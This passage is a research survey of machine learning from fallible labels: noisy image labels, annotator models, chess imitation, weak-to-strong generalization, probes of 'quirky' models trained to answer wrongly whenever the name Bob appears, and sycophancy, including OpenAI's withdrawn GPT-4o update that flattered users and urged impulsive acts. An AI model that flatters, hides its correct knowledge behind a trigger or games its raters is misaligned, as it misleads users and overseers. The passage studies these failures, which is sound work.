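Wei and colleagues also gathered labels for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, using one worker per image. About 40 percent of those labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so collecting more labels from similar workers would only strengthen the wrong answer. Some of the other labels counted as wrong are debatable. Several pictures show a man holding a flatfish, and a worker who answered "man" was marked wrong because the official label was "flatfish".

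To find out whether the pattern of mistakes matters, Wei and colleagues made artificial labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes as the workers' labels. If workers labeled a quarter of trucks as automobiles, the researchers also mislabeled a quarter of trucks that way, but chose them at random. People are more likely to mislabel the trucks that look like automobiles. The table gives the accuracy on new images of a network trained in the standard way on each set of labels.

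| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human mistakes | Accuracy with artificial mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0% | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With 9 percent of labels wrong, the human mistakes lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, while the artificial ones lowered it by less than one. The network also came to assign high confidence to the human mistakes more readily during training. We would expect this if a short rule, such as "boxy vehicles are automobiles", covers many of the human mistakes, while the network has to memorize the artificial ones separately. The difference in accuracy was only about one point on CIFAR-100.

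Some training methods nearly eliminated the difference on CIFAR-10. One called DivideMix first selects the images whose labels look reliable, then uses the rest separately. It reached 92.6 percent even on the worst set of labels. Training methods can therefore often overcome human mistakes on CIFAR-10, probably because most pictures of a truck are still labeled "truck". On CIFAR-100, where the usual label is sometimes wrong, DivideMix reached only 71 percent, compared with 77 percent when it trained on the official labels.

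Recent papers still distinguish human labeling mistakes from artificial noise. *Step-E* (2025) avoids artificial noise in its tests because simply flipping labels only roughly approximates the mistakes found in practice. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares two scores for detecting mislabeled images. One was better under every kind of artificial noise tested, but the other was better on the set of human labels from CIFAR-10N that is 40 percent wrong.

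*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tests another way to find mislabeled images, using signs that the network is memorizing them. About 94 of the 100 images that the method flagged most strongly were mislabeled. But given a random mislabeled image and a random correctly labeled one, the method ranked the mislabeled image as more suspicious only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A method based on memorization will probably miss mistakes that fit a pattern the network has already learned.

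How often people err also depends on who they are and how they work. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses CIFAR-10H, another set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images. If one person's label is picked at random for each image, 5.1 percent of the labels are wrong, compared with 17.2 percent in one of the Mechanical Turk sets.

### Learning who wrote the example

If different people label in different ways, a network can predict the labels better by recognizing who labeled each example. Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested this on three collections of language problems in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). They trained BERT, a language model, with and without a code that identified the worker who produced each example.

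The code raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.6 to 55.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. BERT could also often identify the most productive workers from their writing alone, so removing the code wouldn't necessarily hide who wrote an example.

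Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by workers who had written none of its training data. In five such tests on OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection of the same size. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. The new workers might have written harder questions, so the researchers also moved a small share of the examples by each of the most productive workers into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that worker's examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT had done worse before because it hadn't learned the worker's habits. On MNLI, which has far more examples and a more even spread of workers, accuracy changed only slightly.

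The workers in this study wrote the questions or sentences and also supplied the answers, so the results mostly concern writing habits rather than mistaken labels. But they show that a network can improve its score by using information about the labeling process, and that the score can then overstate how well the network has learned the task.

### Estimating each labeler's error rates

Knowing who gave each label can also help us recover the true labels. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the labelers' error rates and the true labels together, without anyone checking the answers.

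Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo each label 2,000 photographs as trucks or cars. Half of the photographs show trucks, but nobody has told the person analyzing the labels. Ana is right about 80 percent of each kind of vehicle, and Ben about 90 percent. Cleo never calls a car a truck but calls four trucks in five cars. Apart from these tendencies, their mistakes are unrelated. The method works as follows:

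1. Guess the label of each photograph by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each labeler gives each answer for trucks and for cars. In this first round, Cleo appears to call 75 percent of trucks cars, and Ben appears to call 19 percent of cars trucks.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each photograph shows a truck. For a truck, multiply the estimated share of trucks by each labeler's probability of giving the answer they gave if it is a truck. Do the same for a car, and compare the two products.
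4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that a photograph with a 13 percent probability counts as 0.13 of a truck. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The table follows four of the photographs. The last column uses the error rates that exactly reproduce the labelers' pattern of answers.

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority vote | Probability of a truck, first round | Probability of a truck, final |
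|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Truck | Car | Truck | 93% | 97% |
| Truck | Car | Car | Car | 5% | 26% |
| Car | Truck | Car | Car | 13% | 64% |
| Car | Car | Car | Car | Under 1% | 2% |

In the third row, the method picks "truck" although the majority answered "car". If the photograph shows a truck, the three answers have a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. If it shows a car, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. Cleo's "car" is weak evidence because she says it about most trucks too, and Ben is more reliable than Ana. Over all 2,000 photographs, majority vote is right 87.6 percent of the time, which is worse than Ben alone, and the Dawid–Skene method is right 91 percent of the time.

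It can use how often the labelers agree to infer that Ben is more reliable. Three people with two possible answers can respond in eight ways, and the frequencies of those responses give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of trucks and two error rates for each person. If the labelers' mistakes are independent once we know what the photograph shows, the frequencies determine the unknowns, except that swapping "truck" and "car" throughout and assuming the labelers are mostly wrong fits just as well. The same kind of reversal turned Dana's 39 good chess moves into mistakes.

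People who use the method remove the ambiguity with outside knowledge. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines labels from two language models. It assumes that each model is right more often than wrong, and it starts the calculation from 400 trusted human labels.

According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the Dawid–Skene method can be much better than majority vote when labelers have different tendencies. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three labelers per item who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid–Skene recovered 88 percent of the true labels, and majority vote recovered 79 percent.

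### When the labelers share a mistake

Now suppose that 300 of the trucks are pickups, and that Ana, Ben and Cleo all label every pickup a car. Their labels would be the same if pickups really were cars and were easy to recognize. The method therefore gives each pickup a probability close to 1 of being a car, and counts all three labelers as correct. Adding more labelers who make the same mistake would bring that probability even closer to 1.

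The calculation fails because it assumes independent mistakes. A less extreme overlap also reduces the value of extra labelers. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, *N* voters are worth only about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this formula to a language model that attempts the same mathematics problem several times and takes a vote. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, and a thousand would count as only 3.3. Asking the model to use a different strategy on each attempt seemed likely to make its errors less alike, but this didn't solve the problem.

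The same limit applies to the 240 or so CIFAR-10N images that three workers mislabeled in the same way. Because the three labels agree, they don't reveal the mistake. A network trained on many other images might correctly classify one of these pictures as a truck rather than an automobile, but only if the workers usually labeled similar pictures correctly.

### Predicting blunders in chess

Chess is useful for studying mistakes because strong programs can evaluate any move, and websites have recorded billions of moves by players of known strength. We can treat each position as a case and the move someone played as its label. Players are normally trying to win, so the intended concept is a good move, and their blunders are labeling mistakes.

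In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict the labels, which were human players' chess moves, including their mistakes. Each network learned from 12 million games on the chess site Lichess between players of similar strength, as measured by their ratings. At the skill level it predicted best, each network correctly predicted 51 to 53 percent of moves. The strongest version of Leela, a powerful chess program, reached 46 percent.

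Each network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting Maia search through the consequences of possible moves lowered this accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although such a search normally makes a program play better.

Maia also predicted blunders better than the strong programs did, although less accurately than it predicted good moves. A separate network predicted whether a player was about to blunder, defined as playing a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was right 71.7 percent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50 percent. Another network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players who had faced a common position had blundered, with an accuracy of 76.9 percent. Blunders are therefore partly systematic, since the position helps to predict them.

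Later work supports this mixed picture. *Maia-2* (2024) presents a model that predicts errors better than the original networks, but bad moves are still harder to predict because they can be more random. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked Maia's play for biases that earlier research had documented in people, and found most of them. Maia favored captures and checks, for instance, but showed no reluctance to move pieces backward. The latest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1 percent of human moves, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which lists capturing natural mistakes among the model's uses.

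### Outplaying the players it learned from

A model trained on the games of weak players can also play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models called ChessFormers on Lichess games between players rated up to a fixed limit. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the game, and were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

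They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among moves. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for the players. At a lower temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes likely moves more likely. When τ is near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move.

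Suppose two players face the same position, and each finds the good move 40 percent of the time. The rest of the time, one player moves the rook and loses it, and the other moves the bishop and loses it.

| | Good move | Rook blunder | Bishop blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second player | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Average at temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

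Each player usually blunders, but the good move is the most common choice overall. A model that learned the average of their choices and sampled from it at temperature 1 would do no better than the players. Zhang and colleagues prove this for players who each supply an equal share of the labels in every position, because the expected result of copying them is the average of their results, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes the model pick the most common move more often, much like taking a majority vote.

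If both players make the rook blunder, the good move averages 40 percent and the blunder 60 percent. At temperature 0.1, the model then blunders 98 percent of the time. Averaging helps only when different players make different mistakes, or when a single player makes them inconsistently.

The ChessFormer experiments fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. We would expect this if players mostly choose sensible moves but occasionally blunder in very different ways. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, at least in the common positions they could compare, and think this is probably why.

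Maia's blunders are compatible with ChessFormer's improvement. Maia predicts the move to which it assigns the highest probability, so it too leaves out blunders that only a few players make. It can predict a blunder correctly only when it gives that blunder a higher probability than any other move for players at that level. Lowering a model's temperature would make the model play such blunders more often.

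The low temperature doesn't come from the data either. A method that judged models only by how well they fit the games would keep temperature 1, which matches the players' choices most closely. The experimenters chose a lower temperature and checked the result by having the models play Stockfish, a strong chess program.

### Experts who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with simulated experts who wrote sentences about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The experts' false answers were scattered over many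 possibilities, so the correct answer could be the most common even if only a fifth of them gave it.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. A model may still do better than most of them if the people who know the subject write about it more. Suppose 1,000 people misunderstand a point of law and write one comment each, while ten lawyers understand it and write 200 comments each. The correct answer then appears 2,000 times and the misconception 1,000 times. If the lawyers wrote no more than everyone else, the misconception would be far more common than the correct answer.

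A preference for simple rules can also help where no expert knows the answer. One expert might know which city a person was born in, and another which country that city is in. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model may learn to combine the two facts if that is simpler than memorizing the answer to every such question. But if the first expert is wrong about the city, the model will carry that error into its new answer.

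### What a model of weak players contains

A model that imitates weak players can still have the information needed to play better. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises a similar possibility for image networks trained on shuffled labels, whose inner layers might retain more information about the true labels than their answers show.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) examined this in Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about each position, such as whether a particular piece was under threat, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate whatever rating the network was imitating, so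 the network still represented a threat when it predicted that a weak player would overlook it.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. In new positions of the same kind, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Maia-2 had also learned from much stronger players and could already find the best move in these positions when given a high rating, which makes the result less surprising. A network trained only on weak players might contain less information about the best moves. The retraining also used best moves identified by a chess engine as labels.

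## Experiments with language models taught by fallible supervisors

Suppose we train a language model on Tom's answers after it has read thousands of correctly worked sums. It might learn to leave out the carry, or his answers might trigger its existing ability to add, and it would carry correctly. Maia-2 could find better moves than the weak players it imitated because it had also learned from strong ones. Language models have likewise read the work of many people who know more than their labelers, so training on fallible labels might either bring out the intended concept or overwrite it.

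### Small models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small language models in place of fallible people. They call the model that supplies the labels the weak supervisor, and the larger model that learns from them the student. For each task, they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples.
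2. They trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the student recovers 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, for a PGR of 50 percent. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that later studies adopted the same three steps.

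The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Performance gap recovered by ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
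| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues improved the results on each task, although none of their methods worked on all three. On the language questions, they changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In chess, they trained a series of models, each labeling examples for a larger one. For the chatbot task, they first trained the student on the text of the answers without the ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

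The chatbot task resembles how companies train assistants more closely than the other two tasks do. Its "correct" labels were people's choices between answers, so even a PGR of 100 percent would only mean that the student predicted those choices as well as the ceiling model did. If the raters shared a preference for pleasant but wrong answers, the ceiling model would have learned that preference.

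### How students copy mistakes

Students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can happen only if the students copy some mistakes. If a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 83, at most 70 of those shared answers can be right, so at least 13 are copied mistakes.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the chatbot task often rose and then fell during training. The fall began well before the student had seen every example once, so repeated exposure to the same labels can't explain it. The student was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

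Burns and colleagues expect ordinary training on unlimited data to end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. The calculation for Tom had the same outcome, because with enough labels, describing any pattern of mistakes took fewer bits than listing the mistakes one by one. Pretraining might delay this. A pretrained model is like a programming language with addition built in. The intended concept takes only a few bits to describe, but the supervisor's mistakes may take many. If describing the pattern of mistakes takes 10,000 bits and the supervisor gets one yes-or-no label in ten wrong, listing the mistakes takes fewer bits until there are about 21,000 labels.

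Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The errors of small models seem to be hard for large models to reproduce. Human errors may be much easier to reproduce, because large models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

### Random and systematic mistakes by the supervisor

Burns and colleagues also tested how much the kind of mistake matters. They trained simple classifiers on the lists of numbers that represent science questions inside a language model. The supervisor could use only the first part of each list, while the student could use the whole list and so could copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest.

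The student did little better than this supervisor and copied many of its mistakes. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to make the same share wrong. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they used a supervisor with 300 of the numbers and flipped some of its labels at random. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, as MDL did when Tom made five slips in addition to his dropped carries.

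Where the mistakes were also mattered when they trained whole language models. They made several sets of labels with the same share of mistakes but in different places, such as on the longest questions, and the PGR varied widely between sets. Students learned the mistakes on long questions much faster than a small model's mistakes. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

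In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying it. The average PGR fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the training method that reinforced the student's confidence, it fell from around 80 percent to 4.6 percent, though the student did much better on some tasks than others. Imitation would be almost as easy for a model that could predict its human labelers perfectly, and such a model could become the human simulator of the diamond thought experiment.

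For this reason, Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic about questions that people can't judge. The students' pretraining data may also have contained many of the answers, for instance from online forums, whereas nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability. An experiment with photographs partly avoids this problem. AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, labeled pictures for two networks pretrained without labels. The students reached 60.7 and 64.2 percent, recovering 58 and 42 percent of the gap. A student can therefore be more accurate than its supervisor even when its pretraining data didn't contain the answers, but people had still chosen the categories and could check the results.

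### Which mistakes a student inherits

A later theoretical paper, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), describes more exactly which mistakes a student filters out when it learns by a linear method, such as fitting a weighted sum of fixed features. The student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

Suppose a house's price depends only on its size, and size is the only feature the student can use. One appraiser overvalues large houses and undervalues small ones, with an average squared error of 4. Another is swayed by paint color, which is unrelated to size, and has an average squared error of 9. Given enough examples, a student of the first appraiser learns all of that appraiser's error. The second appraiser's errors average out, so the second student ends up more accurate despite having the less accurate teacher.

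Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled examples may not be enough to tell which supervisors to trust. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not an error they all share, such as Ana, Ben and Cleo's habit of calling pickups cars. A few trusted labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor, though no weighting removes a shared error. The number of trusted labels needed depends on how the supervisors differ, not on how many features the student has.

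Two papers from 2025 also found limits to what the student can do alone. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves bounds on the student's error that depend on the quality of the supervisor, and advises against training for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* examines training a pretrained model briefly on weak labels. When the labels are biased, the resulting estimate generally doesn't approach the right answer as the amount of data grows. The pretrained model is also biased, and mixing two biased sources doesn't usually cancel the bias.

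*Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a small set of trusted labels to train a network that predicts which of the weak supervisor's labels are reliable. The student learns only from the labels that the network predicts are reliable, and each student can then supervise the next one. This could remove a systematic mistake like Tom's if the trusted labels included some carry problems. For questions that nobody can answer, there would be no trusted labels, so the network would have to guess from easier questions which labels were reliable.

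### Models that make mistakes for Bob

A model that gives a wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice".

One of the twelve tasks was to judge whether a sum was right. The model should accept 23 + 14 = 37 for Alice, but for Bob it should accept a sum only if the answer's first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 14 = 47. In another task, Bob confused north with east and thought a city was in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude was greater than zero. The researchers trained eight base models on each task separately, making 96 quirky models.

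They then trained probes, simple classifiers like the ones used to read Maia-2's internal state. They trained each probe on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones. For sums, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the researchers tested on the hardest questions | Average score |
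|---|---|
| A probe that had learned Bob's answers | 0.53 |
| The best kind of probe trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's | 0.79 |
| A probe that had learned the correct answers, tested on Alice's | 0.87 |

The best probes recovered about 75 percent of the gap between Bob's answers and the correct ones. When the probes were trained on questions of every difficulty, they recovered 89 percent.

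These probes were ambiguous in the same way as the reporter in the diamond thought experiment. On Alice's questions, the model's output is the same as the right answer, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either. When the name changed to Bob, probes of the middle layers usually tracked the right answer, but probes of the later layers sometimes tracked the output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. They didn't need the answers to Bob's questions to apply this rule, but they found it by comparing layers on tasks where they knew the answers.

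They also tried probes that learn without labels by looking for features that take opposite values for a statement and its negation. On difficult questions, one kind of probe recovered 54 percent of the gap when it trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15 percent when it trained on everyone's questions at once, including the difficult ones.

The experiment shows that a model can learn a systematic mistake without losing the correct concept. Mallen and colleagues' models still had to work out the right answer whenever the name was Alice. A model trained only on Tom's answers would have no such examples, so it might behave differently. For questions that nobody can judge, there would be no correct labels to train on, and no way to check whether a probe was detecting the truth or something that closely resembled it.

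The internal states might still provide a warning. The researchers used only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behavior, then looked for unusual patterns in the probes' readings. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. This method detects that the model is working differently, but it doesn't determine which answer is right.

### Labels that predict one another

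If the student already has the concept, we might not need the supervisor's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label the examples itself, then trained it on those labels. Their method searches for the labels with the highest score

U = α Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions).

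Here *x*ᵢ is an example, *y*ᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to that label given all the other labeled examples. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, or how well the labels predict one another. The constant α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true.

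The search begins with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, especially early on, some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

The sum resembles a description length because labels that predict one another well take few bits to write down using the pretrained model as the code. Here we search for the labels themselves, whereas in ordinary MDL we search for the rule that most briefly describes a fixed set of labels.

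But the sum leaves out most of the bits needed to specify the concept. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 1,024 concepts, each of which determines every label. Sending the labels one after another takes ten bits in total, because the early labels have to identify the concept. In the sum, the model predicts each label from all the others, which already identify the concept, so each label adds zero bits. The score is therefore the same for all of these concepts, as long as the model can recognize each of them from examples.

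Calling every statement true also makes the labels easy to predict, so the score penalizes contradictions. Without the penalty, the search almost always ended with every statement labeled true when the task was to compare two chatbot answers.

The table gives the accuracy of models after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | Correct labels | The method's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from people |
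|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | – |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | – |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

Five people who tried the blog task were right only 60 percent of the time, so the method brought out an ability that the labelers didn't have. This is stronger evidence than the result for helpful answers, because the correct labels came from the bloggers, who had reported their own gender. For helpfulness, an answer counted as better if most of four human raters preferred it. The method predicted the majority's preference better than a model trained on individual ratings did, but agreeing with the majority counted as success even if the majority was wrong.

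Wen and colleagues tested whether the model was simply tolerant of mistakes by giving it correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the accuracy of the method's labels. The method's labels always worked better. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, found that random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. The results may differ because the method's mistakes come from the model's own understanding of the task, so the model might make them anyway. Wen and colleagues also put the examples in a prompt rather than training the model further on them, which leaves fewer examples over which random flips can cancel out.

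The method fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model to judge which of two poems was better, without describing this preference. The method's labels were no better than random guesses, because the model judges poems by criteria unrelated to the sun. Even a fallible supervisor would add information here that coherence alone can't provide.

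They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. The scores came from another model trained to rate answers, so this comparison also depends on which answers that model had learned to rate highly.

### Finding the wrong concept without noticing

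Because the method needs no labels, it can also run on questions that people can't judge, but it is then hard to tell which concept it has found. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods on examples where the model could easily detect a feature other than truth. These methods included a variant of Wen and colleagues' search that needs less compute, and probes like those used on the quirky models.

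In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a math problem from two options, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them. The researchers chose that solution at random, so the character's opinion was useless as evidence. The accuracy of most methods still fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation marks in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

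Another test used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. Training a probe on easy questions with known answers didn't solve this. Political leaning seems to have been the most coherent way to label the statements.

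The researchers discovered these failures because they had the correct labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such labels, a method could fail unnoticed until it causes serious harm. They didn't test methods that train the whole model on weak labels, so we can't infer from their results how often Burns and colleagues' students would make the same error.

### Raters who prefer agreement

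Raters produce labeled examples of a "good answer" by comparing two of an assistant's answers to the same question, and the label records which one they preferred. Companies train a *preference model* to predict these labels, then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the assistant may learn *sycophancy*, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth.

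Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or friendlier, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Each feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features with the largest effects, but people also favored truthful answers.

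Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote several replies to a user who stated each one. Some replies only corrected the user, some also explained the error, and some argued convincingly that the user was right. The preference model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the convincing falsehood higher than the simple correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45 percent of the time.

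Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the people who held the false belief, so flattery can't fully explain their mistakes. Sometimes they couldn't tell which argument was right. The researchers could count the mistakes because they knew the answers, but if nobody could check a claim, a persuasive falsehood would get a good rating.

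The preference model could still distinguish truth from agreement. It selected less sycophantic replies when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation. Its ordinary scores therefore didn't reflect every distinction it could make, much as the quirky models represented answers they didn't give to Bob.

More recent measurements suggest that raters prefer agreement less strongly and less uniformly than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of ratings.

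| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, from users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from people in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreeable answers concerned cases where the user was right, so agreeing was not a mistake. When users made valid factual claims, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Whether raters reward wrong answers thus depends on the raters and the subject.

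Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even accurate ratings could teach a model to agree too much. If users are right in 90 of 100 conversations, "agree with the user" is a short rule that fits most of the good answers. The rule that fits all of them is to agree only when the user is right, which requires knowing the facts. The mistake comes from the simplicity of the rule and not from the labels, as it does when someone leaves the century exception out of the leap year rule.

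The study used a language model as a grader to judge whether claims were valid and how far the answers agreed with them. The grader's labels matched the majority human label on 92 percent of a test set. The measurements are therefore useful for ordinary claims, but they don't provide a way to detect undeserved agreement with claims that neither people nor the grader can assess.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

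On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had said earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

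Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version without the new signal.

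The trial with users was a poor check on the ratings because it also measured what users liked, and people who reward flattery during training will probably reward it during a test. The expert testers compared the model with OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company recognized the problem within days because excessive flattery is easy to see in a conversation. But a confident wrong answer to a question that neither users nor experts can judge could earn the same approval without anyone noticing.
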